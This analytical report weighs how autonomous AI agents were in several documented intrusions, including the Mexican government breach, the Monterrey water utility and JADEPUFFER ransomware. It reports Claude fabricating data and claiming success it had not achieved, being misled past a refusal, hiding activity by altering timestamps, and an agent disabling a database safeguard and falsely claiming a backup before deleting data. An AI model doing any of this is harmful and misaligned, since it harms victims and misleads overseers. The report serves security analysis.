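Most of the attempted intrusions failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes among roughly 30 targets and has not given an exact number. Check Point Research mentions the 30 targets but not that only a handful were breached. It lists lateral movement and the sorting of stolen data among the work AI did "across roughly 30 target organizations", but both require getting in first. At most of the targets, AI's work was therefore limited to reconnaissance and failed intrusion attempts.

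Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises the question of how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. Nobody can answer that, because there is no comparable campaign by human hackers against the same targets. A low success rate might also suit the attackers if each attempt took only a few minutes of their attention. The success rate has little bearing on how much of the work AI did, because failed attempts are also part of that work.

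Claude made errors that people had to deal with. Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham told Congress that Claude also sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic has not published an error rate.

These mistakes may have raised Claude's share of the work, since effort spent on false leads presumably counts towards the percentage. An unreliable agent could therefore score higher than a reliable one. But the mistakes also created work for the human operators, which would lower Claude's share. Anthropic writes that they required "careful validation of all claimed results", which is hard to reconcile with its examples, in which a person reviews several hours of work in as little as two minutes.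 Perhaps the operators validated results at other times, or not very carefully. CyberScoop describes the human review as constant, and Anthropic calls the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The missing indicators of compromise

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, and Check Point Research acknowledges that this "limited independent verification". Toby Murray, a computer scientist, points out in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that investigators usually include them. Without them, a company could not tell from Anthropic's report whether GTG-1002 had attacked it.

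Several security researchers objected to Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that its techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* that Anthropic made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. BleepingComputer, a security news site, quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "marketing guff" and got no answer when it asked Anthropic for technical details.

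Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a senator alarmed by the news that people who want "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic does stand to gain from the story, since it sells AI to defenders and uses the report to argue that they need it. But the company also admitted that attackers had used its product to break into companies and governments.

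Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham also told Congress under oath that the company had passed technical indicators to its partners, including other AI labs. Some outsiders could therefore have checked part of the account, but none has published the result of such a check.

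Indicators such as network addresses and file fingerprints would also have settled less than many of the critics implied. They could have confirmed that an intrusion took place and perhaps connected it to a known group, but not shown whether Claude or a person chose a command. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which bear more directly on the 80 to 90 percent figure. She pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had intervened. Anthropic could have released a few edited sessions without naming a victim.

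Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the story for a different reason. He didn't believe that attackers could get Claude to do what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery and refusals. Later attacks and tests don't prove what happened in September 2025, but they make it much harder to dismiss the account as technically implausible. By late December 2025 the attacker in the Mexican breach was using Claude Code inside government networks, and within five months of Anthropic's disclosure, the company's Mythos Preview model had completed a 32-step simulated intrusion.

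The attribution to China also rests on Anthropic's word, although the company has explained some of its reasoning. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Graham added that the operators kept to Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. China's foreign ministry responded that Anthropic had no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Graham's explanation is that American models were the best available.

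### Later cases

The attack catalogue of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes the campaign in detail and lists the techniques involved, but nearly every item cites Anthropic's report, so the entry offers little independent confirmation. The 2026 analysis by Guru and colleagues adds detail, but it also comes from Anthropic.

The most useful independent evidence comes from Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers. In June 2026 its researchers found a server in Hong Kong, holding 2,431 files, that attackers had left open to the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), published in July, describes the contents. The attackers had broken into a Thai government system and taken government employees' names and identity numbers. They had also compromised two Taiwanese companies and an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints.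 Hunt.io suspected a Chinese operation because of the attackers' notes in Simplified Chinese, their infrastructure and their choice of targets, but it did not name a group.

Language models produced hundreds of the files. Claude Code ran the commands, kept sessions going and divided the work into parallel tasks, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. This was possible because Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, can work with models other than Claude. This arrangement is close to what Saade had expected of Chinese state hackers. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Claude can do, and Anthropic may have been able to see little or none of the activity.

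Hunt.io published a full list of indicators, so other defenders can check its account, which they could not do with Anthropic's. Hunt.io's account supports the general claim that suspected Chinese attackers have used AI agents in live intrusions against governments. The models reworked attack code after failed attempts, which suggests that they were using results to choose what to try next. Paganini (2026) goes further in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, saying the attackers used the two tools to automate attacks.

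Hunt.io's report does not corroborate the 80 to 90 percent figure. It gives neither AI's share of the work nor the number of human instructions, and some of its evidence suggests that people worked directly on the systems. The attackers had created test entries in the Thai database, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of hands-on access. The file names followed no consistent pattern, which suggested several people working independently rather than one automated pipeline. Hunt.io writes that the models were "wired into the workflow", but also describes their role as "real-time attack assistance". The published evidence clearly shows that AI carried out parts of these intrusions, but it does not establish who directed them.

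Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, which targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and the work inside victims' networks among many agents running in parallel, much as the GTG-1002 framework had. Anthropic writes that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This time it published indicators of compromise for several groups, but it is still the only witness to GTG-10007's use of Claude. Its description of the human role is consistent with the earlier case, with people still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results across the attacks it investigated.

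## How much a human directed: the Mexican government breach

Anthropic never published the prompts that the GTG-1002 attackers typed to Claude, so outsiders cannot check how closely people steered it. The breach of Mexican government agencies is much better documented. Gambit, an Israeli startup, recovered files from servers that the attacker controlled, and those files contain both the attacker's prompts and the commands that AI ran in response.

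Gambit first described the breach in late February 2026 and published a technical report, *A Single Operator, Two AI Platforms, Nine Government Agencies*, on 10 April. SOCRadar, another security company, published a detailed summary of that report, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). Gambit had reason to want attention, since it came out of stealth on 25 February with $61 million in funding and used the breach to promote itself in the funding announcement (Gambit Security, 2026). The announcement blames "a single AI-directed attacker", which literally means that the AI directed the person.

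Two other companies have examined material from the same attacker. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* draws on a server the attacker left exposed, which held conversations between the attacker and Claude. Trend Micro matched the attacker to Gambit's case using the indicators of compromise Gambit had published. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, studied one of the intrusions at Gambit's request and described it in *AI in the Breach*. The three companies' accounts are not fully independent, because Dragos worked with Gambit and Trend Micro may have found some of the same logs. GTG-1002 has had no comparable outside examination.

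### The campaign

The attacker started preparing in November 2025. According to SOCRadar, the preparation included a structured project, prewritten prompts and approved command patterns, which presumably let Claude Code run certain commands without the attacker approving each one. The intrusions began in late December, and Trend Micro found that the attacker had compromised six government bodies by 4 January. The campaign lasted until mid-February.

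One early target was the SAT, Mexico's federal tax authority. Claude at first refused to help, but the attacker misled it into treating the work as authorised. About 40 minutes after the refusal, the attacker had code running on a live SAT server. Other victims included Mexico City's civil registry, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility.

Claude Code did the interactive work, writing and revising attack code, exploring networks and helping the attacker gain fuller control of individual machines. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed what the attacker had collected. A program of 17,550 lines gathered details from 305 SAT servers and sent them to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports, about 8.5 per server. Dragos describes a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, that the attacker used as the main tool after breaking in. This is probably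 the same program, in which case Claude wrote the software that sent the data to GPT-4.1.

A human seems to have set the attack's larger aims. SOCRadar credits the attacker, rather than either model, with building one service that looked up taxpayers in the SAT's live systems and another that used the results to forge official tax certificates. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI proposed the forgery scheme or chose which agencies to attack.

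### Five commands per prompt

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands and 34 sessions. Simple division gives a rough picture of how often the attacker stepped in.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | about 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | about 156 |
| Prompts per agency, if there were nine | 1,088 ÷ 9 | about 121 |
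| Commands that followed another command with no new prompt | (5,317 − 1,088) ÷ 5,317 | about 80%, at the least |

The last figure is a minimum because each prompt can come directly before only one command, and some prompts may have led to none. It is similar to Anthropic's 80–90 percent for GTG-1002, but Anthropic was estimating the share of the work that AI did.

Check Point's July press release describes "minimal human direction between steps". The numbers support this if a step is a single command, since Claude usually went from one command to the next without hearing from the attacker. But the press release gives the number of commands and not the number of prompts, so readers cannot tell that the attacker sent a new message for every five commands. The introduction to the Check Point Research report leaves out "between steps", which makes its claim much harder to defend, because someone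 who types 32 messages in a working session is taking an active part in it.

The 1,088 prompts also far outnumber the four to six critical decisions per campaign that Anthropic reported for GTG-1002. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic counted only the interventions it considered critical, while a prompt can be trivial. Even so, the attacker in the Mexican breach seems to have worked much more closely with the model than GTG-1002's operators did. Check Point Research wrote in May that the two campaigns had a "similar architecture", which may be true of the software but is weak evidence of how the people behaved.

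Gambit attributes about 75 percent of the remote command execution to Claude. Neither SOCRadar nor Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* explains where the other quarter came from. The attacker probably typed some of it, since Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a mixture of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. If the 5,317 commands are that 75 percent, there were roughly 1,800 others, which is more than the number of prompts. This estimate may be wrong, because the 5,317 could include commands that Claude ran on the attacker's own machines. But if the attacker typed even half of those 1,800 commands, they did a substantial amount of the operator's work by hand.

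### What the average hides

An average of 4.9 commands per prompt is compatible with very different ways of working. Suppose an attacker types twenty prompts that lead to one command each, then a single prompt that leads to 82. The attacker steers the AI closely in the first twenty exchanges and leaves it to work alone in the last, but the average is still about 4.9. Gambit's totals are equally consistent with a session in which every prompt led to four or five commands. The distribution of commands per prompt would be more informative, especially if it showed the longest runs of commands without a prompt and what Claude did during them.

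Commands also vary a lot in how much they do. One might list the files in a folder, while another might start a script that searches hundreds of machines. Gambit recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts, so the count of 5,317 commands could greatly understate how much activity the AI set off. The count also leaves out GPT-4.1's part of the operation, where a program requested the analyses without anyone typing a prompt for each one.

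The prompt count has the opposite problem because it leaves out direction that the attacker gave in advance. Check Point Research reports that after gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied a file of stored password data and altered timestamps to hide the activity, without a prompt to do either. The attacker had saved long hacking notes that Claude read at the start of each session, and Check Point Research considers Claude's behaviour consistent with those notes. Claude may have decided when to take these steps, but a person had probably supplied the idea. The count also includes some prompts that tried to overcome Claude's objections and contained no decision about the attack.

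A person can also direct an agent by watching it. Trend Micro, which had the attacker's conversations with Claude, concludes that the attacker "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent" and used it mainly as an assistant. Whenever Claude went in an unwanted direction, the attacker interrupted and corrected it. These interruptions are the most important evidence of human direction in the case because they show that the attacker was following what Claude was doing. When the attacker let ten commands pass without comment, they may have decided to let Claude carry on, or they may not have been watching. The totals would be the same in both cases.

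Trend Micro lists sixteen kinds of task that the attacker gave Claude, including mapping internal networks, searching databases for passwords and downloading data. These tasks cover most of what a human operator would do after a break-in, but in Trend Micro's account a person generally assigned them. This explains how the same article can describe AI agents "executing attacks from initial access to data exfiltration" while calling this one an assistant.

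The revision of the attack code at the SAT shows how hard it can be to separate the attacker's work from Claude's, even over a few minutes. Gambit's log records eight edits to a script in seven minutes, or about one every 50 seconds. SOCRadar credits the edits to Claude in a caption but to the attacker in the text. The edits came so fast that Claude almost certainly wrote the code. The attacker could still have read each error and typed a short instruction before the next attempt, or could have typed nothing.

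Elsewhere, Claude found a weakness in how a server ran its scheduled tasks and proposed several ways to use it to gain full control. It then changed one of the scheduled scripts. Since Claude offered options, the attacker presumably chose one, but the summary does not record a choice. If the attacker did choose, Claude had already found the weakness and narrowed the options, which is more than an assistant usually does.

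It is much harder to judge how much a human directed later intrusions in Mexico. Unit 42 investigated an April 2026 compromise of a Mexican transport organisation, in which the attackers ran a series of numbered scripts and repeatedly fixed the ones that failed. The attackers' server hosted NextChat, an open-source page for chatting with language models. Unit 42 infers that models wrote the replacement scripts, which is plausible, but people also number their scripts and fix their mistakes. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's case but doesn't say that the same attacker was responsible. It describes an AI-assisted operation and says the attackers left their prompt history exposed. However, it gives no count of prompts or commands, so nobody could calculate from its account how often a person stepped in.

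### Who carried GPT-4.1's advice to Claude

GPT-4.1's reports were fed back into the attack, so they could have influenced which target came next. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said there were thousands of reports with ready-made plans, "telling the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next" and which credentials to use. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, which quotes him, inserted ChatGPT's name as the author of the reports. That is consistent with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1.

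Simpson describes AI making recommendations to a person. Check Point goes further in its July blog post, saying that the second model, GPT-4.1, was "automatically tasking follow-on activity". If that were right, GPT-4.1 would have been assigning Claude's tasks, with no human decision between analysis and attack. That would be strong evidence that AI was the operator.

The other accounts do not support the word "automatically". Live Science writes that the hackers fed the reports back to Claude, and SOCRadar writes that the attacker could feed findings from one part of the operation into the other. In May, Check Point Research itself said only that the attacker's setup used GPT-4.1's output to task new Claude sessions, without saying who did the tasking. Most likely, a person passed the results from GPT-4.1 to Claude. It is unclear how much that person decided, because nobody has published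 how often the attacker followed GPT-4.1's recommendations. An attacker who always took the top one would, in practice, have let GPT-4.1 choose the target.

Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, the blog post that accompanied the May digest, says that "the attacker ran the entire operation with commercial AI handling the exploitation work". That is closer to the evidence than the July post, which says that "The AI ran the operation." Check Point's download page for the report calls the single human operator "1 AI Operator".

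### The target that Claude picked out

The best example of Claude choosing for itself comes from the Monterrey water utility, which the attacker broke into in January 2026. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly AI-written scripts. The attacker had given Claude a broad instruction to gather intelligence across the utility's office network, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had any earlier interest in industrial equipment.

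While exploring the network, Claude found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and ordinary office systems. The industrial side, known as operational technology (OT), includes the machines that run physical processes such as pumping and treating water. Nobody had told Claude to look for OT systems, but it identified the server as a possible route to them, classed it as a valuable target and looked for a way in.

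The server's login page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, put together a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. Even a successful login might not have let the attacker control the water supply, since the server was a gateway rather than the equipment itself.

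Claude's choice of the gateway is evidence of autonomy that a count of commands cannot provide. A person set a general task, and the AI found something the person had not anticipated and recognised its importance. The attacker apparently lacked the knowledge to do so. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* says that the attacker "had no meaningful OT knowledge" and that the AI provided it. In this part of the attack, the person gave few instructions and little substantive direction, because people cannot give useful instructions about a system they don't understand.

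A person had chosen the water utility and ordered the survey, so Claude was only selecting one machine inside a network it had been sent to explore. Dragos calls Claude's analysis independent but does not say in its blog post whether the attacker saw the result and approved the password attempts before they began. The evidence that Claude found the server without being asked is stronger than the evidence that it attacked the server without being asked, which would be a larger step.

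Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion, while Trend Micro calls it an "assistant". The descriptions may differ because the companies examined different evidence. Dragos had mostly scripts, which show what the AI produced but not the messages that led to them. Trend Micro had conversations, which show a person interrupting and correcting Claude. The attacker may also have supervised the first break-ins closely and given Claude more freedom by January. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since Claude could carry out nearly all the technical work while following a person's orders.

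Dragos writes that in its investigations it has not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure, and that the models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, likewise says that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

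The Mexican breach as a whole falls between an AI-run and an AI-assisted operation. Claude issued most of the commands on victims' systems and made some real choices, so it did far more than a chatbot giving advice. But the attacker sent frequent instructions, watched the work and corrected it. The intrusion at the water utility fits the definition of an AI-run operation fairly well, while the early break-ins that Trend Micro describes look more like a person working through a fast and capable assistant. "Minimal human direction" therefore accurately describes only some stretches of the campaign.

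### Conflicting accounts

Check Point's press release seems to credit the wrong model with the commands in the Mexican breach. It attributes the 5,317 commands and 34 sessions to GPT-4.1, which the attacker used for analysis. SOCRadar's summary gives the same totals alongside Claude Code's share of the remote commands, and Check Point's own blog post ties the 34 sessions to live exploitation, for which the attacker used Claude. This is probably an editing error, but a reader who takes it at face value would think the attacker used GPT-4.1 to run attacks.

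The accounts also disagree about how many organisations the attacker breached. Gambit counted nine, including the water utility. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies and a financial institution. Dragos counted eleven government organisations and the water utility. Some of the difference may depend on what counts as a breach. Gambit's list includes Mexico City's health department, where the attacker exploited an email server, but SOCRadar's table gives no figure for stolen records there. The difference may also depend on what counts as one organisation. Jalisco's state government is one entry on Gambit's list, but the attacker planted hidden software in twenty of its agencies. Check Point's "nine" is therefore reasonable, but the average of 121 prompts per agency depends on which count is used.

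The record counts are less certain. Check Point says the attacker extracted 400 million records. SOCRadar lists 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records, which together slightly exceed that total. But Live Science quotes Gambit's report as listing only "295 civil records". Someone may have left out the word "million", though 295 million would not match SOCRadar's figure either. Without the civil records, the largest categories on SOCRadar's list add up to roughly 270 million, so Check Point's total depends heavily on the disputed figure.

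The record counts are also not counts of people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, dead people, duplicates or some mixture, and Gambit's phrase "195 million identities" is misleading. For the electoral institute, SOCRadar reports 13,800 voter card records taken and an estimate of tens of millions within reach. Reports of the breach can easily confuse records taken with records within reach.

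Sources disagree on how long the campaign lasted and how many attackers took part. *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the first news coverage, reports that the activity lasted about a month. The later technical report extends it to mid-February, for a total of roughly seven weeks. Gambit attributes the breach to one person, but Live Science refers to a small group and Trend Micro to a "group". The number of attackers affects the question of human direction because, if several people were working at once, the record of prompts from one set of servers might miss some of their instructions.

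*AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (OECD, 2026) notes that Mexican authorities denied the breach. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of harm involving AI, still classified the case as an incident. The denials deserve some weight because the authorities can inspect their own systems, whereas Gambit reconstructed events from the attacker's side. But the authorities have an obvious interest in denying the theft of tax and voter data, and an organisation that failed to notice an intruder may sincerely believe there wasn't one.

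The evidence that the intrusions happened is considerably stronger than the denials. Trend Micro found the attacker's conversations and matched them to Gambit's indicators, and Dragos examined hundreds of files from the water utility. Anthropic also investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it had found nothing in its own logs. This evidence doesn't establish how many records the attacker took. An attacker's server is good evidence of which commands ran, but the totals could partly rest on summaries by Claude, which overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign. Neither SOCRadar nor Live Science explains how Gambit counted the records.

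### Known flaws and ordinary defences

The attacker mostly relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Gambit recovered twenty exploits, each written for a different catalogued flaw, and some victims were running systems that their makers no longer supported. SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's findings recommends installing security updates, replacing unsupported systems, changing and protecting important passwords, and dividing networks so that one compromised machine doesn't give an attacker access to all the others.

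At the water utility, the attacker got in and took several thousand procurement and bidding records but repeatedly failed to move further through the network. SOCRadar attributes those failures largely to better maintenance and more careful handling of passwords. Trend Micro similarly found cases in which the attacker gave up because Claude could not find a path through a well-secured network, and it writes that AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations".

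The weak defences may also help explain why Claude needed so little direction. These flaws and techniques are well documented in public, so Claude's training data presumably covered most of them, and an instruction to get into a neglected server left few hard decisions to make. A better-defended network would have required harder decisions, and the attacker might have had to step in more often or give up sooner. The ratio of five commands to a prompt comes from one attacker using the models of early 2026 against badly maintained systems, so it could be quite different for a newer model or a stronger target.

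## Who chose the next step: a one-hour database theft and the FortiGate campaign

Unlike the investigators of the Mexican breach, who could read what the attacker typed, Sysdig saw no prompts from the database theft of May 2026. It saw the commands that reached the victim's systems and inferred from their style and timing that an AI was present, but it does not name a model. Check Point Research cites the theft as a sign that AI makes operational decisions in real time, a conclusion that depends on Sysdig's inference being correct.

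### Four moves to an internal database

The attacker first used a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, to take control of an internet-facing machine. Using two sets of cloud credentials from that machine, the attacker got into the victim's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took a login key from a store of secrets there. The attacker used the key to log in to a bastion, a gateway machine through which staff reach an internal network, and then used a password file on the bastion to get into the internal database.

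| Time on 10 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The attacker connects to the marimo machine |
| 18:24:14 | The search for credentials begins |
| About 18:38 | The marimo session ends |
| 19:26:31 | The attacker first uses a stolen credential at AWS |
| 19:26:52 | The attacker requests the login key |
| 19:30:30 | The attacker logs in to the bastion |
| 19:31:40 | The attacker searches the bastion for passwords |
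| 19:31:53 | The attacker lists the database's tables |
| 19:32:01 | The attacker copies a table named "credential" |
| 19:32:23 | The attacker copies six tables in one request |

Sysdig reported all of these times except the end of the marimo session, which is inferred from its statement that the first AWS request came 48 minutes later. The theft took almost 69 minutes, although Sysdig says it took "under one hour" and Check Point Research repeats the claim.

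The 48-minute pause matters more than the extra nine minutes. Sysdig suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause. (It calls this a four-minute gap, which doesn't fit its own timeline.) A person could have moved them and only then started the agent. Sysdig is most confident about the 113 seconds on the bastion, where it considers the agent's role "unmistakable". Alger (2026) goes much further, writing in Security Magazine that AI drove the attack entirely.

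### Agent, script or fast human

Sysdig finds four clues on the bastion that suggest an AI composed the commands during the session, rather than someone writing them beforehand. It accepts that speed and automation prove little, since good scripts have both.

One clue is the choice of database tables. Sysdig argues that the attacker guessed their names, because nothing on the bastion identified the application that used the database. The names resemble those in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, but Langflow has no table called "credential". Sysdig reasons that a tested script would not query a table the application lacks, whereas a language model might generate a wrong name.

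But the attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying that one, so its name was probably on the list. If the attacker read the list and picked out a valuable table, the clue is better evidence of a decision but weaker evidence of a language model, because a script can also search a list for the word "credential".

Another clue is a Chinese comment, meaning "See what else we can do", above a block of commands. Sysdig writes that a script has no internal monologue, and that a person could not have left the comment while sending commands from six addresses less than a second apart. The published times don't support that speed, because the five blocks of commands on the bastion for which Sysdig gives times are between 8 and 22 seconds apart. The six addresses add little evidence, because the attacker's traffic went through a Cloudflare service that automatically spreads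 requests across many addresses.

Sysdig also saw signs of an agent in the format of the commands. They put markers between results, limited the length of some outputs and discarded error messages, which suits a language model that can take in only a limited amount of text. Sysdig concedes that a well-made script may do any one of these things but finds the combination convincing. It does not report how often scripts written by people combine all three, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

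The best clue is that later commands used what earlier ones had found. The attacker searched the bastion for passwords and used one to open the database 13 seconds later. In AWS, the attacker asked for the login key 20 seconds after seeing a list of secrets. Sysdig acknowledges that a script could also do this if its author had written enough code to pick out the right values.

A fast human could paste prepared commands about every 15 seconds, but would struggle to read each result and write a new block of commands in that time. An ordinary script would normally need much less time, unless its author had added pauses or the connections were slow. The intervals roughly fit a model reading output and writing the next command. A script that a language model wrote in advance is harder to rule out. Such a script could contain the odd comment and the markers, and could also look for a password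 in the usual places. In that case, AI would have built the tool but made no decisions during the theft.

An agent still most likely carried out the two minutes of activity on the bastion. The decisions it made there were small, such as which files to read and which tables to copy. Sysdig says adaptation matters most to defenders, but its account of this theft does not show the agent adapting to an obstacle. Nor does it establish who chose the victim or what instructions the agent had. Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, says attackers are replacing "their scripts with AI", not being replaced by it. His claim is more modest than Check Point's and fits the evidence better.

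### The FortiGate attackers and their AI-written plans

In the FortiGate case, Amazon's threat researchers found the attacker's plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon published its findings on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). A day later, the Cyber and Ramen blog published an analysis, which Check Point Research cites, that identified two of the AI models used as DeepSeek and Claude. Amazon mentions at least two commercial providers but does not name them.

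Ordinary programs seem to have done the mass break-ins. They searched the internet for firewalls with exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Other programs extracted passwords from the stolen firewall settings. Once the attacker connected to a victim's network, another tool mapped it and produced a ranked list of targets.

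Amazon's researchers concluded that AI had written much of this software, partly because the code was clumsy. Its comments merely repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting than reliability. Amazon does not describe a model running inside these programs, only AI being used to write them. Check Point Research writes that the attackers used DeepSeek and Claude "to compromise FortiGate devices worldwide", but breaking into the firewalls left fewer decisions to a model than any other part of the campaign.

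The models had more influence after the break-in. One helped develop tools and wrote attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker used another to help move through particular networks. In one case, the attacker gave it the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that the existing tools could not.

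Some of this exchange was automated. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes an intrusion at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker obtained valid passwords from the company's firewall, connected to the internal network and fed reconnaissance results into a program called ARXON, which passed them to the models. The models returned attack plans, target priorities and assessments of weaknesses while the intrusion was under way.

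Accounts differ on whether a model also carried out the plans. Cyber Security News (2026), summarising the Cyber and Ramen analysis, writes that the system used Claude to run attack tools "autonomously" inside victims' networks. CyberInsider mentions only planning and assessment. Amazon describes AI generating commands and a human attacker who "struggles to adapt when conditions differ from the plan". If Claude had been running the tools and choosing what to try next, it should have done some of that adapting. Amazon's account describes an AI-assisted operation, though the attacker may have given Claude control in some intrusions.

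The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest, automated routes. Notes on the server recorded closed ports, services that the victims had already patched, and flaws that didn't apply to the target's operating system. The final assessment of one confirmed victim described its key systems as "well-protected". When the attacker met good defences, they moved on to an easier target.

AWS rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but could not compile custom attack code or work out why an attempt had failed. The attacker still took complete sets of account credentials from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware. AWS attributes this reach to AI and thinks the campaign would otherwise have required a much larger and more skilled team.

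The attacker's lack of skill makes it harder to say who chose the next step. Someone who cannot judge a plan will probably follow it, in which case the model effectively chooses the next step even though a person types the commands. But the person still decided which networks to ask about and when to give up. Amazon discusses the models' role under the heading "AI as a force multiplier", the description that Check Point says no longer fits AI. Check Point Research still lists the campaign in its section on AI as a live operator.

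### Ransomware run by an agent

Check Point had a stronger case by September 2026. Its *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表 サイバー脅威はAIをめぐり新たな段階へ* (2026), a Japanese press release about the July–August edition of its digest, describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation. A human started it, and an AI model then carried out the extortion from end to end. Check Point presents it as the first "agentic ransomware" its researchers have confirmed, but doesn't credit Sysdig, which had named and described the operation in July.

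Clark (2026) gives the original account in *JADEPUFFER*. The attack began on an internet-facing machine running Langflow, where the agent searched for passwords and keys, copied a database, explored nearby services and set up a way to keep in contact with the attacker. Clark writes that researchers had planted text for the agent to find and that a "jail" captured one of the files it saved, so the machine was very probably a decoy.

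The main target was a separate server that held a company's databases and software configuration. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then began deleting whole databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the configuration items even by paying.

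This agent adapted to failures much more clearly than the agent in the May theft. After it created an administrator account on the target, its first login failed. Twelve seconds later it tested a default login and prepared a simpler password. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it produced a 15-line fix that changed how the password was stored, deleted the broken account and created a new one. The next login worked.

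A person could have approved each of those steps, or typed "fix it", but could hardly have diagnosed the problem and written the code so quickly. A script could have included the same repair only if its author had foreseen the fault. The agent also read a storage service's response in the next command after it arrived in an unexpected format, and when a database rule blocked a deletion, the agent's next command switched off the rule. Clark counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code in the operation, and it is hard to imagine anyone preparing for so many specific problems.

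The planted text could be even better evidence, because a conventional script could not have understood it. Clark writes that the agent took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. But Clark does not publish the text, the action or the time between them, so outsiders can't rule out that a person read it.

The evidence about human direction is much weaker. Clark could not see the agent's instructions or configuration. The agent connected to the main target with an administrator's password, and Clark does not know where the password came from. If a person supplied it, that person probably also chose the victim, and "end to end" would describe only what the agent did after it connected.

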